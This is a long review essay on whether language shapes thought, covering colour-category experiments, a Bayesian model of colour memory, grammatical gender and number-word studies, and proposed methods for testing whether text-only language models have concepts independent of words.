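The left half of the brain handles most language in most people and receives the right half of the visual field first, so if words affect colour discrimination, the effect might be stronger on the right. In 2006 Aubrey Gilbert, Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Richard Ivry showed people a ring of coloured squares, all alike except one, and asked which side the odd one was on. When it was on the right, English speakers found it about 24 milliseconds faster if its colour had a different name from the others, such as a green among blues, than if all the squares had the same colour name. They showed no such advantage when it was on the left. The Psychologist reported that in a second experiment, a verbal task removed the advantage on the right but a spatial task did not.

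Drivonikou, Kay and colleagues (2007), in *Further evidence that Whorfian effects are stronger in the right visual field*, found a category effect in both halves of the visual field, stronger on the right. This is consistent with a role for language, since the two halves of the brain exchange information, but it is weaker evidence than an effect on one side alone. Christoph Witzel and Karl Gegenfurtner failed to reproduce the difference between the sides in a series of experiments published in 2011. They suspected that the original colours had not been equally far apart to the eye. Even a small error in choosing the colours could produce a difference of 24 milliseconds.

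According to *Chromatic Perceptual Learning but No Category Effects without Linguistic Input*, category effects in infants and toddlers involve the right half of the brain and begin to appear in the left half around the time children learn colour words. If so, children have some colour categories before they learn words for them, and learning the words changes how the brain handles those categories.

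Oliver Wright, Ian Davies and Anna Franklin reported in 2015 that effects of language on colour memory were not reliable.

### Memory as a weighted average

In *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference*, Cibelli, Xu and colleagues (2016) offer an explanation of why the effects appear only sometimes. Suppose someone sees a colour and later tries to recall it. Her memory of the particular shade is right on average but noisy. She also remembers its category, such as green, which indicates roughly what the shade was. The model combines these two pieces of evidence.

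Let $m$ be the trace and $\sigma_m^2$ its noise variance, which is larger when the memory is less certain. Let $\mu_c$ be the centre of the category and $\sigma_c^2$ the category variance, which is larger when the category covers a wider range of shades. If both distributions are normal, the probability that the original colour was $S$ is

$$P(S \mid m, c) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(m-S)^2}{2\sigma_m^2} - \frac{(S-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)$$

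This is highest where the pull of the trace balances the pull of the category:

$$\frac{m-S}{\sigma_m^2} = \frac{S-\mu_c}{\sigma_c^2}$$

Solving for $S$ gives the estimate, a weighted average of the trace and the category centre:

$$\hat{S} = \frac{\sigma_c^2\, m + \sigma_m^2\, \mu_c}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_m^2}$$

Suppose the trace is at 50 on a hue scale, the category centre is at 40, and the category variance is 9. With a noise variance of 1, the estimate is (9 × 50 + 1 × 40) / 10 = 49. With a noise variance of 9, it is (9 × 50 + 9 × 40) / 18 = 45. The category shifts the answer by 1 in the first case and by 5 in the second, even though the person, the colour and the language are the same. Someone with a very clear memory would hardly show the effect, and an experimenter could easily miss it.

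The formula also explains why a boundary makes colours easier to tell apart. Add another category centred at 60, and take colours at 48 and 52, with noise and category variances of 9. If each colour goes with the nearer category, the estimates are 44 and 56, so a gap of 4 has become a gap of 12. Two colours at 44 and 48, both in the lower category, become 42 and 44, and their gap shrinks from 4 to 2. In a language with one category for the whole range, nothing would push 48 and 52 apart. (The full model lets both categories pull on every colour, in proportion to how well each applies. Here that changes the estimates by only about 0.1.)

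Cibelli and colleagues tested the role of uncertainty by asking 20 English speakers to recreate greens and blues on a colour wheel. Sometimes the original stayed on the screen, and sometimes it disappeared one second before they could respond. The errors were much larger after the delay, and a model with both *green* and *blue* as categories fitted them better than models with only one or neither. At least 14 of the 20 said afterwards that they had remembered the colours using names or verbal descriptions, such as "seafoam" or "olive green". The categories in this experiment may therefore have come from inner speech, as the interference studies would suggest.

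They then applied the model to Roberson's earlier data on English, Berinmo and Himba, a language of Namibia. Berinmo speakers use *wor* for roughly yellow, orange and brown, and *nol* for green, blue and purple. People saw a colour briefly and then picked it out from a pair. They did best when the two colours had different names in their own language. A model with Berinmo categories fitted the Berinmo speakers' scores with a mean squared error of 0.0017, compared with 0.0080 for a model with English categories. The English model fitted the English speakers' scores better, at 0.0006 against 0.0019. Comparing Himba and English gave the same pattern. The researchers had stretched the model's output to match the range of the human scores, so these fits show which pairs are harder but not how large the effect of language is.

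A less obvious prediction is that two colours in the same category can be easy or hard to tell apart depending on which came first. With the centre at 40 and variances of 9 again, suppose someone has to remember 42 and then choose between 42 and 46. Her estimate is 41, which is much nearer 42 than 46, so she'll probably choose correctly. If she has to remember 46 instead, her estimate is 43, and she'll probably choose 42, which is wrong. People's scores in all three languages show this asymmetry, and it wouldn't follow if names simply sharpened the boundary.

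The Russian results fit reasonably well too. The squares were in full view, but neighbouring shades are hard to distinguish, so perception itself was uncertain. That would explain why there was an effect in the near trials but not in the far ones. If rehearsing digits makes the category unavailable, it is equivalent to letting $\sigma_c^2$ grow without limit, so the estimate approaches the trace.

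The model can be used to explain away a failed replication, because a defender of weak relativity can say that the participants must have been too certain. It is useful only when researchers vary or measure uncertainty separately, as Cibelli and colleagues did by varying the delay. The model also applies to any category, whatever its source. A category that infants have before they speak could bias memory in the same way, so researchers need to compare languages to connect the bias to words.

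### How a label could change a colour in the brain

The weighted average describes people's behaviour but not how neurons might produce it. Tomasello, Shaman and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*. Their network simulates 12 brain areas, including areas for vision and for hearing and producing words, with connections modelled on anatomy. When simulated neurons are active together, the connections between them strengthen. The network is not a language model and processed no text; its "colours" and "words" were patterns of stimulation.

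The researchers first stimulated the network with two overlapping patterns for light and dark blue, two for shades of green, and separate patterns for the sounds of words. They then made two copies of the network and stimulated colours and words together in each. In the "English" copy, each pair of shades shared a word. In the "Russian" copy, the two blues had different words and the greens still shared one.

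When two shades share a word, activity for either one spreads to the same word circuit, and the shades come to activate more of the same neurons. If the shades have different words, they connect to different circuits, and more neurons respond to only one shade. Across the areas compared, the distance between the activity patterns for the two blues was 11.93 in the Russian copy and 7.92 in the English one. For the greens, it was about 7.1 in both.

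Much of that gap is expected, because the total includes the word areas, where two words naturally produce more different activity than one. The visual areas are more informative. The distance between the blues there was 7.27 before the model learned any labels. It rose about 5% in the Russian copy, to 7.62, and fell about 3% in the English copy, to 7.02. Weak relativity predicts small shifts like these. They resemble a 2009 result in which an unexpected change between light and dark blue produced a stronger brain response in Greek speakers, who also have two words for blue, than in English speakers.

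The simulation shows that such a mechanism could work, but the learning rule and the choice of labels make the direction of the result fairly predictable. It also leaves unclear why rehearsing digits removed the Russian speakers' advantage within minutes, when learning changed the network's connections permanently. Both could be true if the difference in the visual areas comes mainly from activity returning from the word areas. One could check this by silencing the word areas while stimulating the network with a colour. If the difference vanished, the network would behave much like a Russian speaker rehearsing digits.

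### Grammatical gender

Unlike colour words, grammatical gender usually gives no information about an object, so an effect on thought would be more surprising. The word for "bridge" is feminine in German and masculine in Spanish. In 2003 Lera Boroditsky, Lauren Schmidt and Webb Phillips reported that German speakers described bridges in English with words such as *elegant*, while Spanish speakers preferred words such as *strong*.

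This became one of the best-known examples of linguistic relativity, though the study was never published in full. Anne Mickan, Maren Schiefke and Anatol Stefanowitsch tried to replicate it in 2014 and failed. Phillips and Boroditsky had also reported that people judged an object to be more like a picture of a man or woman when the object's grammatical gender matched the person's, but a preregistered replication in 2022 did not reproduce that effect either. Steven Samuel, Geoff Cole and Madeline Eacott reviewed the literature in 2019 and found that support depended heavily on the task and that many of the positive results had other good explanations. People asked whether a bridge is more like a man or a woman, for example, may use grammatical gender because they have little else to base an answer on. This is Pinker's objection again, and it has held up better here than it did for colour.

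### Exact numbers without number words

The Pirahã of Brazil have no words for exact numbers. Peter Gordon reported in 2004 that they could match small groups of objects but became less accurate as the groups grew beyond two or three. In 2008 Michael Frank, Daniel Everett and others showed Pirahã adults a line of objects and asked them to lay out the same number of other objects. The adults did this almost perfectly with up to ten objects when they could pair them off by sight. They made errors when the researchers hid the line before they responded or turned it so that pairing was harder.

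On the 2008 results, the Pirahã understand what it is for two groups to match exactly. What they lack is a way to keep an exact quantity in mind when the objects are out of sight. (Caleb Everett and Keren Madora later found errors in another village even when the objects were in view, so this reading isn't secure.)

Culture remains a possible cause, as Kaplan warns, because people with little use for exact numbers would also get little practice with them. Two studies make it harder to attribute the whole effect to culture. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and others tested deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up without a conventional language and communicated with gestures of their own. These adults used money and lived among people who count, yet they could not reliably match groups of more than three. In 2022 Benjamin Pitt, Edward Gibson and Steven Piantadosi tested 30 Tsimane' adults in Bolivia,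 who share a culture but differ in how far they can count. They matched quantities exactly only within the range of number words they knew, and estimated beyond it. Those who count further may also have had more schooling, but schooling alone does not easily explain why each person's limit follows their own counting range.

This is the closest the human evidence comes to a strong effect. It does not establish the strong claim in its general form, since people can overcome the limit by learning to count. English speakers also seem to depend on number words from moment to moment. In 2012, Frank and other researchers gave English speakers similar matching tasks with verbal interference. They too estimated instead of counting, although they had known how to count since childhood.

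## Whether text alone can give concepts, and how the human tests carry over

The people in these experiments had all seen colours and handled objects, whatever language they spoke, but a text-only model has done neither. Researchers need some reason to think that such a model can have concepts before asking whether words influence them, and philosophers disagree about whether text alone could provide concepts.

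### Meaning as relations between concepts

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment in 2020 to argue that text alone can't teach what words mean. An octopus eavesdrops on two people's conversation and learns to use their words correctly. If it then has to pick out a coconut from other objects, neither its skill with the word "coconut" nor the words that usually accompany it will help, because the octopus has never encountered the things any of these words refer to.

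Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that the example assumes that reference, the link between a word and things in the world, determines meaning. People understand "perpetual motion machine", though none can exist. Even for ordinary objects, reference seems secondary. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or, among intelligent ants, consist of a scent. Nobody who learned the word considered all these cases, but people can see that each would be a stamp, because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards were introduced, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them.

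According to conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts. For example, *stamp* is related to *payment*, *letter* and *delivery*. Piantadosi and Hill think a model that has learned these relations has part of the concept. They also conclude that researchers can't tell which meanings a model has by looking only at its design or training data, and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

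Text could teach a model these relations because the people who wrote it were using the concepts. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced those movements. They also cite a physics result in which researchers reconstructed the geometry of a system with several dimensions from a record of one dimension. That works only for some systems, so the analogy shows that models could conceivably recover concepts from text, but not that they do.

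A board game provides more direct evidence. Kenneth Li and others trained a small transformer only on lists of Othello moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report that probes could read whether each square was black, white or empty from the model's internal states, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers changed the internal state for one square, the model's next move fitted the altered board. A model can therefore recover a structure that nobody described to it. But Othello has a few strict rules, and sentences about rings and fingers are a much messier record of how things fit together. Millière and Buckner also point to later work suggesting that the model learned many local rules of thumb rather than a single coherent picture of the board.

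Conceptual role theory also has problems, which Millière and Buckner review. The philosopher Ned Block, who developed a version of the theory, required a concept's role to connect perception with action, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense. It is also unclear whether statistical links between words are inferences or only resemble them.

Holism causes a different problem for anyone comparing languages. If every relation contributes to a concept's meaning, changing one relation changes all the meanings. *In* and *kkita* (the Korean verb for tight fits) occur in different sentences, so a model trained on English and one trained on Korean would have different concepts by definition, leaving nothing to test. Researchers can avoid this by saying in advance which relations matter, such as what a model infers about how hard it is to pull two objects apart.

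### What the critics think is missing

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reply directly to Piantadosi and Hill. They accept that models have systematic relations between their internal states, but deny that these relations are meaning of the human kind, because people's concepts also have links to the world that models lack. People perceive and handle things, and know what it feels like to adjust their grip. Their ideas have reliable causal connections to the things they are about. They also belong to communities whose members ask each other for reasons and hold one another responsible for what they say. On this view, a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France" without learning that it is, and inherits the order that people have given to their texts without possessing it.

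This objection is more convincing for some categories than for others. Someone who pushes a ring over a knuckle feels it resist, and *kkita* partly describes that kind of fit. It is less obvious what handling could add to the concept of a treaty, which stays in force even if someone burns the paper. A text-only model might therefore lack much of what a Korean speaker knows about tight fits but still have a fairly good grasp of treaties. Piantadosi and Hill could accept most of this. They treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role that matters for some concepts and not others, and note that models trained on images as well as text match human judgments better.

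The crux is whether a model with part of the human concept has a poorer version of it or none. Floridi and colleagues say none. They say the same of models that process images and of robots, on the grounds that a camera supplies only more representations. It's hard to see why this wouldn't apply to people, whose eyes also send signals and not the world itself. (They concede that whether much richer contact with the world could ever be enough is contentious.)

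On their account, models should do well where the training text is plentiful, accurate and consistent, and worse where it is scarce. Researchers can best test this with cases that hardly anyone has written about.

### Inheriting reference from a community

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that reference is much easier to achieve than the octopus example suggests. They imagine a student, Luke, who knows of the mathematician Peano only from a sentence crediting him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete, which Gödel actually proved. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano even though his one substantial belief fits only Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone. Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community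 whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

The argument comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Putnam observed that people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to beeches when they say "beech", because they defer to those who know. A model's training text consists of words that people have used to refer in this way, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer as well. But the model would have to count as a member of the community that uses those words. That may require at least an implicit intention to use them as others do, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have such an intention. Millière and Buckner describe proposals that don't require it, including Jessica Pepp's argument that people can pass on reference by repeating words mechanically.

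If mechanical repetition is enough for a word to refer, though, reference is very weak evidence of concepts. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that even a program that only copies stretches of its source text can produce words that refer, because the words derive their reference from the originals. Hardly anyone would say such a program has concepts.

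Putnam's example of a speaker who can't tell a beech from an elm shows the same gap in a person. The speaker's word "beech" still covers all beeches and no elms, because the community supplies the word-level category. The speaker still lacks the general-purpose concept. A text-only model could easily be in this position with *kkita*. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy (2024) answer Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist standpoint, which holds that meaning depends on what is in the speaker's mind. Whoever is right about reference, a test for concepts has to look at what is inside the model and what the model can do with it.

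### What a model's internal states are for

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that whether a model's internal states refer to things in the world depends on its learning history. A state refers to a thing if training selected that state for carrying information about the thing, because the information helped the model succeed. A text-only model could meet this condition, and taking in images or controlling a robot doesn't guarantee that a model meets it.

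Function also explains how a state can be wrong. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog with a neural state usually caused by flies and occasionally by bees. If the state evolved to detect flies, a response to a bee is an error. If it instead meant whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken.

Next-token prediction mostly selects for states that help predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that in some domains it can also select for states that track whatever produced the text, as the Othello model's states tracked the board. Later training that rewards factual accuracy gives a clearer reason for a state to track the world. Researchers should therefore test a model before and after this training where they can. If only the finished chatbot groups tight fits together, next-token prediction alone was probably not enough to produce that grouping.

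Millière and Buckner argue that the answer depends heavily on which theory of meaning one starts from. They recommend that researchers combine careful experiments on behaviour with interventions on internal states, which can be done without first settling what meaning is.

### Criteria for counting a category as a concept

*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a preprint that had not yet gone through peer review, points out that people have asked the same question about animals and infants. Researchers can't ask infants to name things either, so they look at what infants do. The positions above, together with the psychologists' idea of a general-purpose concept, suggest five criteria for a model. Suppose it already uses *kkita* correctly:

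| Criterion | What the model would do |
|---|---|
| The category applies to unnamed cases | Group a 10 mm peg in a 10 mm hole with a ring on a finger, though no text has given it a verb for the peg |
| It serves several tasks | Show the same grouping when it sorts events and when it recalls them from a long passage |
| It guides inference | Learn that the ring and the cassette need an invented treatment called "blicking", and expect the same of a pen top but not of an apple in a bowl |
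| It recombines with other concepts | Work out what happens to a tightly fitting plug made of ice when the room warms up |
| It survives removal of the word | Still do all this when it cannot use *kkita* |

The peg is a useful case because the model has to infer the fit from the measurements. A description containing "tight" would nearly give it the name.

The recombination test comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Someone who can think that the ring is tight and that the lid is cold should also be able to think that the lid is tight. Success with easy combinations is only weak evidence that a model has concepts. Millière and Buckner report that in controlled tests, standard transformers recombine known words almost perfectly within familiar sentence structures. The models have had much more trouble with new structures, although flaws in the tests may explain some of these failures.

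The positions disagree about how much of this would be enough:

- Piantadosi and Hill could accept successful inference, especially together with recombination, as enough for part of a concept. They have no need of the last criterion, because a concept's role could depend on its word.
- For Mandelkern and Linzen, none of the five is enough for reference, since that depends on belonging to the right community. They allow that a speaker may need to make a few simple inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", but they see no reason why a model couldn't.
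- Floridi and colleagues would not accept even all five.
- Coelho Mollo and Millière would also want to know whether training selected the model's internal states for tracking how things fit.

Passing all five tests should be enough to show that a model has a general-purpose concept in the psychologists' sense, since the tests cover the uses by which psychologists define one. Passing the first four but failing the last would suggest that the concept is lexicalized, meaning the model can reach it only through the word.

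A model that fails one test may still have the concept. In his reply to critics in the *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea notes that many features of thinking with concepts could be important in people without being necessary for having a concept. People's categories also shift with their purposes, so researchers should give people the same written tests and compare their results with the model's.

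### The transfer problem

Human experiments on language and concepts compare people's words with their performance on a non-verbal task, such as sorting silent videos of gaits or pressing a key to match blue squares. A text-only model has no obvious equivalent, because its inputs and outputs are all text. A standard transformer also does about the same amount of computation for every token, so nothing in its timing corresponds to the Russian speakers' faster responses. A model trained on images could be tested with pictures, but that would no longer test what text alone can teach.

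Malt's participants may have silently named the gaits they sorted, but they could also see them. A text-only model learned everything it knows about rings through words, so it makes little sense to ask whether any of its categories are entirely independent of language. A researcher can still ask whether a category is independent of its own name. For example, a model might group tight fits without relying on *kkita*, even though it learned about them through words such as *ring*, *finger* and *push*.

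### Four substitutes for a non-verbal measure

The simplest substitute is a task in which the name never appears. A researcher could write descriptions of 36 events that give shapes, sizes and materials but avoid *kkita* and words such as "tight". She could show the model three at a time and ask which differs most from the other two, much as Kay and Kempton did with coloured chips. She could then build a similarity matrix from many such choices and correlate it with a naming matrix, as in the studies of containers and gaits. She would have to collect the names in separate sessions, because otherwise they would remain in the text the model is processing.

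*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) describes a related design, in which a few examples guide a model to derive a concept from a description. If the model has to answer with a word, it still has to produce the name, even though the question doesn't include it. Asking which events need "blicking" avoids this. In either case, the model may activate *kkita* internally without writing it, just as people may name things silently.

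Researchers can also compare internal states directly. They give the model the same 36 descriptions, record its contextual states in the middle layers, and measure how close each pair of states is, which produces a similarity matrix without asking the model any questions. But two descriptions may produce similar states because they share words, so each event needs several quite different descriptions. Millière and Buckner mention a cautionary case in which probes that had learned to tell true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. The probes had probably learned something that correlated with truth in the original statements.

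Whether researchers start from events or from words also affects what they can find. *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026) used word embeddings from two multilingual models to compare the relations among 196 basic concepts in 81 languages. The relations matched better across languages for social and cultural meanings than for nature and motion. Because this method looks up each concept by a word, it measures lexicalized concepts and could not find a grouping without a name, such as the in-place gaits.

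Another substitute is to suppress the word, as a counterpart to verbal interference in people. Researchers could stop the model from writing *kkita* by setting its probability to zero, but that is like forbidding a person to say a word aloud, which doesn't prevent silent naming. Removing the pattern in the internal states that normally leads to *kkita* comes closer to what rehearsing digits did to Russian speakers. As a control, equivalent to the grid task in the Russian experiment, researchers should do the same with another verb that is about equally common. They should also confirm that the model can no longer produce *kkita* when the context calls for it.

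If the model still groups tight fits together after suppression, that is good evidence that the grouping doesn't depend on the word. It is less informative if the grouping disappears, because the grouping may have depended on the word, or the intervention may have damaged knowledge about fit that the model stores in overlapping patterns.

Interventions can also show whether a model's errors are mistakes about the category. Millière and Buckner explain the method for grammatical number, and it would work similarly here. If a model wrongly groups a loose ring with the tight ones, researchers can check whether a probe classifies the internal state as "tight", then shift the state towards "loose". If the model then groups the ring correctly, the original error probably came from a false representation of the fit.

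The last substitute, changing the training language, requires new models. A researcher could generate text about thousands of events in two versions that differ only in their verbs. One version would have a verb for tight fits and another for loose placements. The other would have a verb for putting things in and another for putting things on. She would then train two models of the same design from scratch, one on each version. Speakers of Korean and English differ in culture and schooling as well as vocabulary, but these two models would differ only in the verbs they learned and in chance variation between training runs, which she could measure by training several models on each version. This is the most direct way to find out how words affect learning. However, the models would have to be small, and results from artificial text might not hold for large models.

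### What each hypothesis predicts

A model might have only word habits, meaning that it can match words to descriptions but has no grouping it can use for anything else. It might instead have concepts that its words influence, as people do under weak relativity, or determine, as under strong relativity.

| Test | Only word habits | Concepts influenced by words | Concepts fixed by words |
|---|---|---|---|
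| Tasks without the name | Choices follow shared wording and break down for new cases such as the peg | Choices follow the physical fit, and borderline cases lean towards the word's boundary | Choices follow the word's boundary, even for new cases |
| Internal states | Descriptions with similar wording lie close together | Similar events lie close together however researchers describe them, with slightly wider gaps at the word's boundary | Events lie close together only if they share a name, and distinctions without a name leave no trace |
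| Suppressing the word | Naming fails, and so does any success that relied on it | Grouping and inference survive, but the lean at the boundary may shrink | The grouping disappears, or survives unchanged if words did their work during training |
| Changing the training language | Names differ, and neither model groups new cases consistently | The two models sort almost alike but differ on borderline cases | The two models sort as differently as they name |

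No single row is decisive. Suppressing the word could ruin performance both in a model with word habits and in one whose words fix its concepts, but only the second would have handled the peg correctly beforehand. A category fixed by words might also survive suppression, and then only changing the training language would show that it came from words.

If a model's words had no effect on its concepts, its results would look like the middle column without the differences at the boundary. Those differences may be small, so researchers need to test many borderline events, such as a 10 mm peg in an 11 mm hole. They also need to state beforehand how large a difference would count as influence, because otherwise almost any small difference could.

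In the formula that Cibelli and colleagues used for colour memory, a category has more influence when the memory is less certain. This suggests a more specific prediction. If words work this way in a model, *kkita* should have little effect when a description gives exact measurements and more effect when it says only that someone put a peg in a hole of about the same size. An equal effect in both cases would count against this account.

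### What could mislead researchers

Models' training data probably includes descriptions of the human experiments. The studies of *kkita* and the Russian blues are well known, so a model that sorts the published examples as Korean speakers do may be repeating its training text. Ordinary text is also a problem, because Korean stories in which someone puts on a ring show how Koreans name that event, and word habits alone would therefore produce a match with Korean naming. Using invented objects and properties helps with both problems. Researchers can also ask the model what the original study found. If it answers correctly, they should not use that study's examples.

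Most large models also learn many languages at once, with far more English than any other language. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) attributes much of the difference in models' performance across languages to this imbalance, and cites evidence that their knowledge of syntax is mostly aligned with English. A model answering a question in Korean is more like a bilingual person than a monolingual Korean speaker, and learning a second language can reorganise a person's existing categories. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities, which could make the reference of its words indeterminate. If a model sorts events the same way in Korean and in English, its words may have no effect on the sorting, or it may use one blended set of categories for both languages.

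Words and tokens don't always match one to one, which matters most for suppression. Korean verbs take many endings, and the tokenizer may split the forms of *kkita* into pieces that other verbs share. Blocking a shared piece would also interfere with those verbs, while missing one form would let the model keep using the word. English *in* is usually a single token, but blocking it would also affect "in March" and "in love", so an intervention has to target the word in its spatial sense.

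Finally, the wording of a prompt can change the result. Millière and Buckner note that superficial changes to a task can make a model's performance collapse. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) found that the length and word choice of models' answers shifted with the language of the instructions, a shift that could be mistaken for an effect on concepts. Researchers should repeat every test with many paraphrases and measure how consistent the model's answers are, much as Malt and colleagues measured agreement within each language group by comparing its two halves. If a model's sorting correlates at only 0.6 between two English paraphrases, a correlation of 0.6 between English and Korean is no evidence that language made a difference.

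## What models infer from word categories

Researchers have tested whether language models treat the members of a category as alike, recognise some as better examples than others, and extend what they learn about one member to the rest. Most of these tests use ordinary English nouns.

### From a description to a word

The most thorough study of this kind is *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (PNAS, 2025). Xu and colleagues gave models a reverse dictionary task. The prompt contains a few descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the word it describes, and ends with a new description and an arrow. After "Earth's natural satellite", for example, the model should produce "moon". Their main model was Meta's LLaMA3-70B, in the version trained only to predict the next token of text, so its successes show what a model can learn from text alone.

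The test used 1,854 everyday objects from THINGS, a database for research on object concepts. LLaMA3-70B produced the right word for 80% of the objects with one example in the prompt and for 89% with 24 examples. Its accuracy was 72% on about 21,400 words of all kinds, including verbs.

To check whether the model was just copying from the prompt, the researchers sometimes included the test description among the examples with a wrong label, such as a random letter. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As the researchers added examples that paired descriptions of other objects with the correct words, the model increasingly gave the right word for the test description, even though none of the examples had supplied it.

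They also recorded the model's contextual state at the final arrow, in the second-to-last layer, and measured how similar the states were for each pair of objects. The resulting similarity matrix changed little once the prompt contained enough examples. The matrix from 24 examples correlated at 0.97 with the matrix from 120, compared with 0.80 for the matrix from one example.

### How well the states match people's judgments

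The researchers compared these states with several kinds of human data, and with FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers:

| Human data | LLaMA3-70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| similarity ratings for 999 pairs of words (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| choices of the odd one out among three pictured objects (correct predictions) | 52% | 43% |
| membership of 962 objects in 23 categories, such as animals and food (correct) | 91% | 78% |

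The similarity ratings come from a dataset that separates similarity from association (coffee and a cup are associated but not similar), and FastText mostly picks up association. On the odd-one-out task, guessing would be right 33% of the time, and no method can score above about 68% because people disagree with each other. LLaMA's states failed most often to match people's choices when those choices were based on colour, as one would expect of a model that has only read about colours.

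A program assigned an object to a category by averaging the states of each category's other members and choosing the nearest average. It didn't ask the model for the category's name. But a dictionary definition often begins with a broader category ("a tool for…"), so the description may already have included the name.

The researchers tested scales such as size in a similar way, but the prompt asked the model for a rating instead of a word. They subtracted the state for a very small animal, the ant, from the state for a very large one, the whale, and compared every other animal's state with the difference. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82. The correlation was weakest for clothing rated by age.

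The brain data came from three people who were scanned while they looked at 8,740 pictures of 720 objects. For each small region of the brain, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of the numbers in LLaMA's states to predict activity, then tested it on objects they had left out. The predictions were best in higher visual areas, including those that respond to faces, bodies and places, and adding FastText improved them little. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of biological plausibility. That reading is rather generous, because a state and a brain region can both reflect whether an object is alive without representing it in the same way.

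### What the reverse dictionary leaves open

Naming an object from its description is a lexical test, because an answer counts as correct only if it is the object's name or a listed synonym. The THINGS database contains only named objects, so the test could not include a category without a name.

The states come from just before the model produces the word, so they probably reflect the word as well as the concept. They clearly contain more than FastText's word lists do, but none of the five sets of word vectors in the comparison came from LLaMA. Comparing the states with LLaMA's own vectors for the same words would show how much the description added.

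The task may also require less understanding than it seems to. When the researchers put the words of each description in random order, accuracy fell only to 78%. "Sky", "night", "round" and "glowing" suggest the moon in any order. Most correct answers therefore need little more than knowing which words go together. The model may still have concepts, since people could probably solve many of the scrambled items too.

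The researchers calculated the similarities, categories and scales from LLaMA's states instead of using its own answers, and they acknowledge that models may not draw on these states when they generate ordinary text. They also gave a range of models multiple-choice tests of understanding and reasoning, and those whose states were organised more like LLaMA3-70B's scored higher. This doesn't show that the models used that organisation to answer, since larger models trained on more text could be better at both. The study is good evidence that text alone can produce an organisation much like that of human concepts, but a different test is needed to show whether a model uses it to draw conclusions.

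### Typical and less typical members

One such test measures typicality. Suppose a model assigns "bird" a probability of 0.20 after "A robin is a" and 0.05 after "A penguin is a". The log-probability of "bird" is then higher for the robin by ln(0.20/0.05), or about 1.4. Researchers repeat this for many birds and correlate the results with people's typicality ratings, as in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021).

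*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), a study of Italian categories, reports that earlier work had found only moderate correlations between models and people. It compared the perplexity of two sentences of the form "X is a type of Y", one with the example that came to people's minds most readily and one with the example that came least readily. Perplexity is lower the more probability a model assigns to a text. Models did worse on categories for which people had named many examples. One drawback of this measure is that it covers the whole sentence, so a sentence about robins could have lower perplexity simply because "robin" is a more common word.

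Word frequency doesn't fully explain which examples models give, though. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. *Oak* made up 95% of the answers for trees, and *carrot* 92% of those for vegetables. *Potato* is more frequent in text than *carrot*, but it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetable answers. The models' favourite answer was also the most frequent in text of the words they gave in only 14 of 96 categories. Models therefore have favourite examples of their categories, as people do, but their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh could compare with human data.

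### From one bird to all birds

A typicality test still uses the category's name, so a strong association between "robin" and "bird" could be enough to pass it. Category-based induction requires more than this association. One person is told that robins have sesamoid bones, another is told that penguins do, and each judges whether all birds have them. Most people know nothing about sesamoid bones, so they have to rely on what they know about birds, and they find the conclusion more convincing when the premise is about robins. To test a model, researchers compare the probability it assigns to "All birds have sesamoid bones" after each premise.

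Arguments with several premises are harder to explain by association. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023) describes two patterns in how people judge them. First, people often find varied evidence stronger. If robins and penguins share a property, that is better evidence that all birds have it than if robins and sparrows share it. A model that only added up how closely each animal's name is associated with "bird" would get this wrong, since sparrows are more typical birds than penguins. Second, extra evidence from another category can weaken an argument, because if rabbits have the property too, it may have nothing to do with being a bird.

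However, robins and penguins appear in decades of published experiments and in a lot of text about birds. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by inventing the whole domain. They made up eight things with names such as "bisder" and "ruper" and arranged them in a tree with three levels of branching. The closer together things were on the tree, the more made-up properties they shared. The categories had no names.

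The researchers continued the training of small text-only models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text with a few passages of these facts mixed in. One fact, "bisder chubbles bragely", appeared for the bisder but not for its closest relative, the ruper. Things on other branches had properties of their own, such as "chubbles rourly". If $P$ is the bisder's property and $C_1, \dots, C_n$ are the control properties from other branches, the induction advantage for the ruper is

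$$A = \ln p(P \mid \text{ruper}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(C_i \mid \text{ruper})$$

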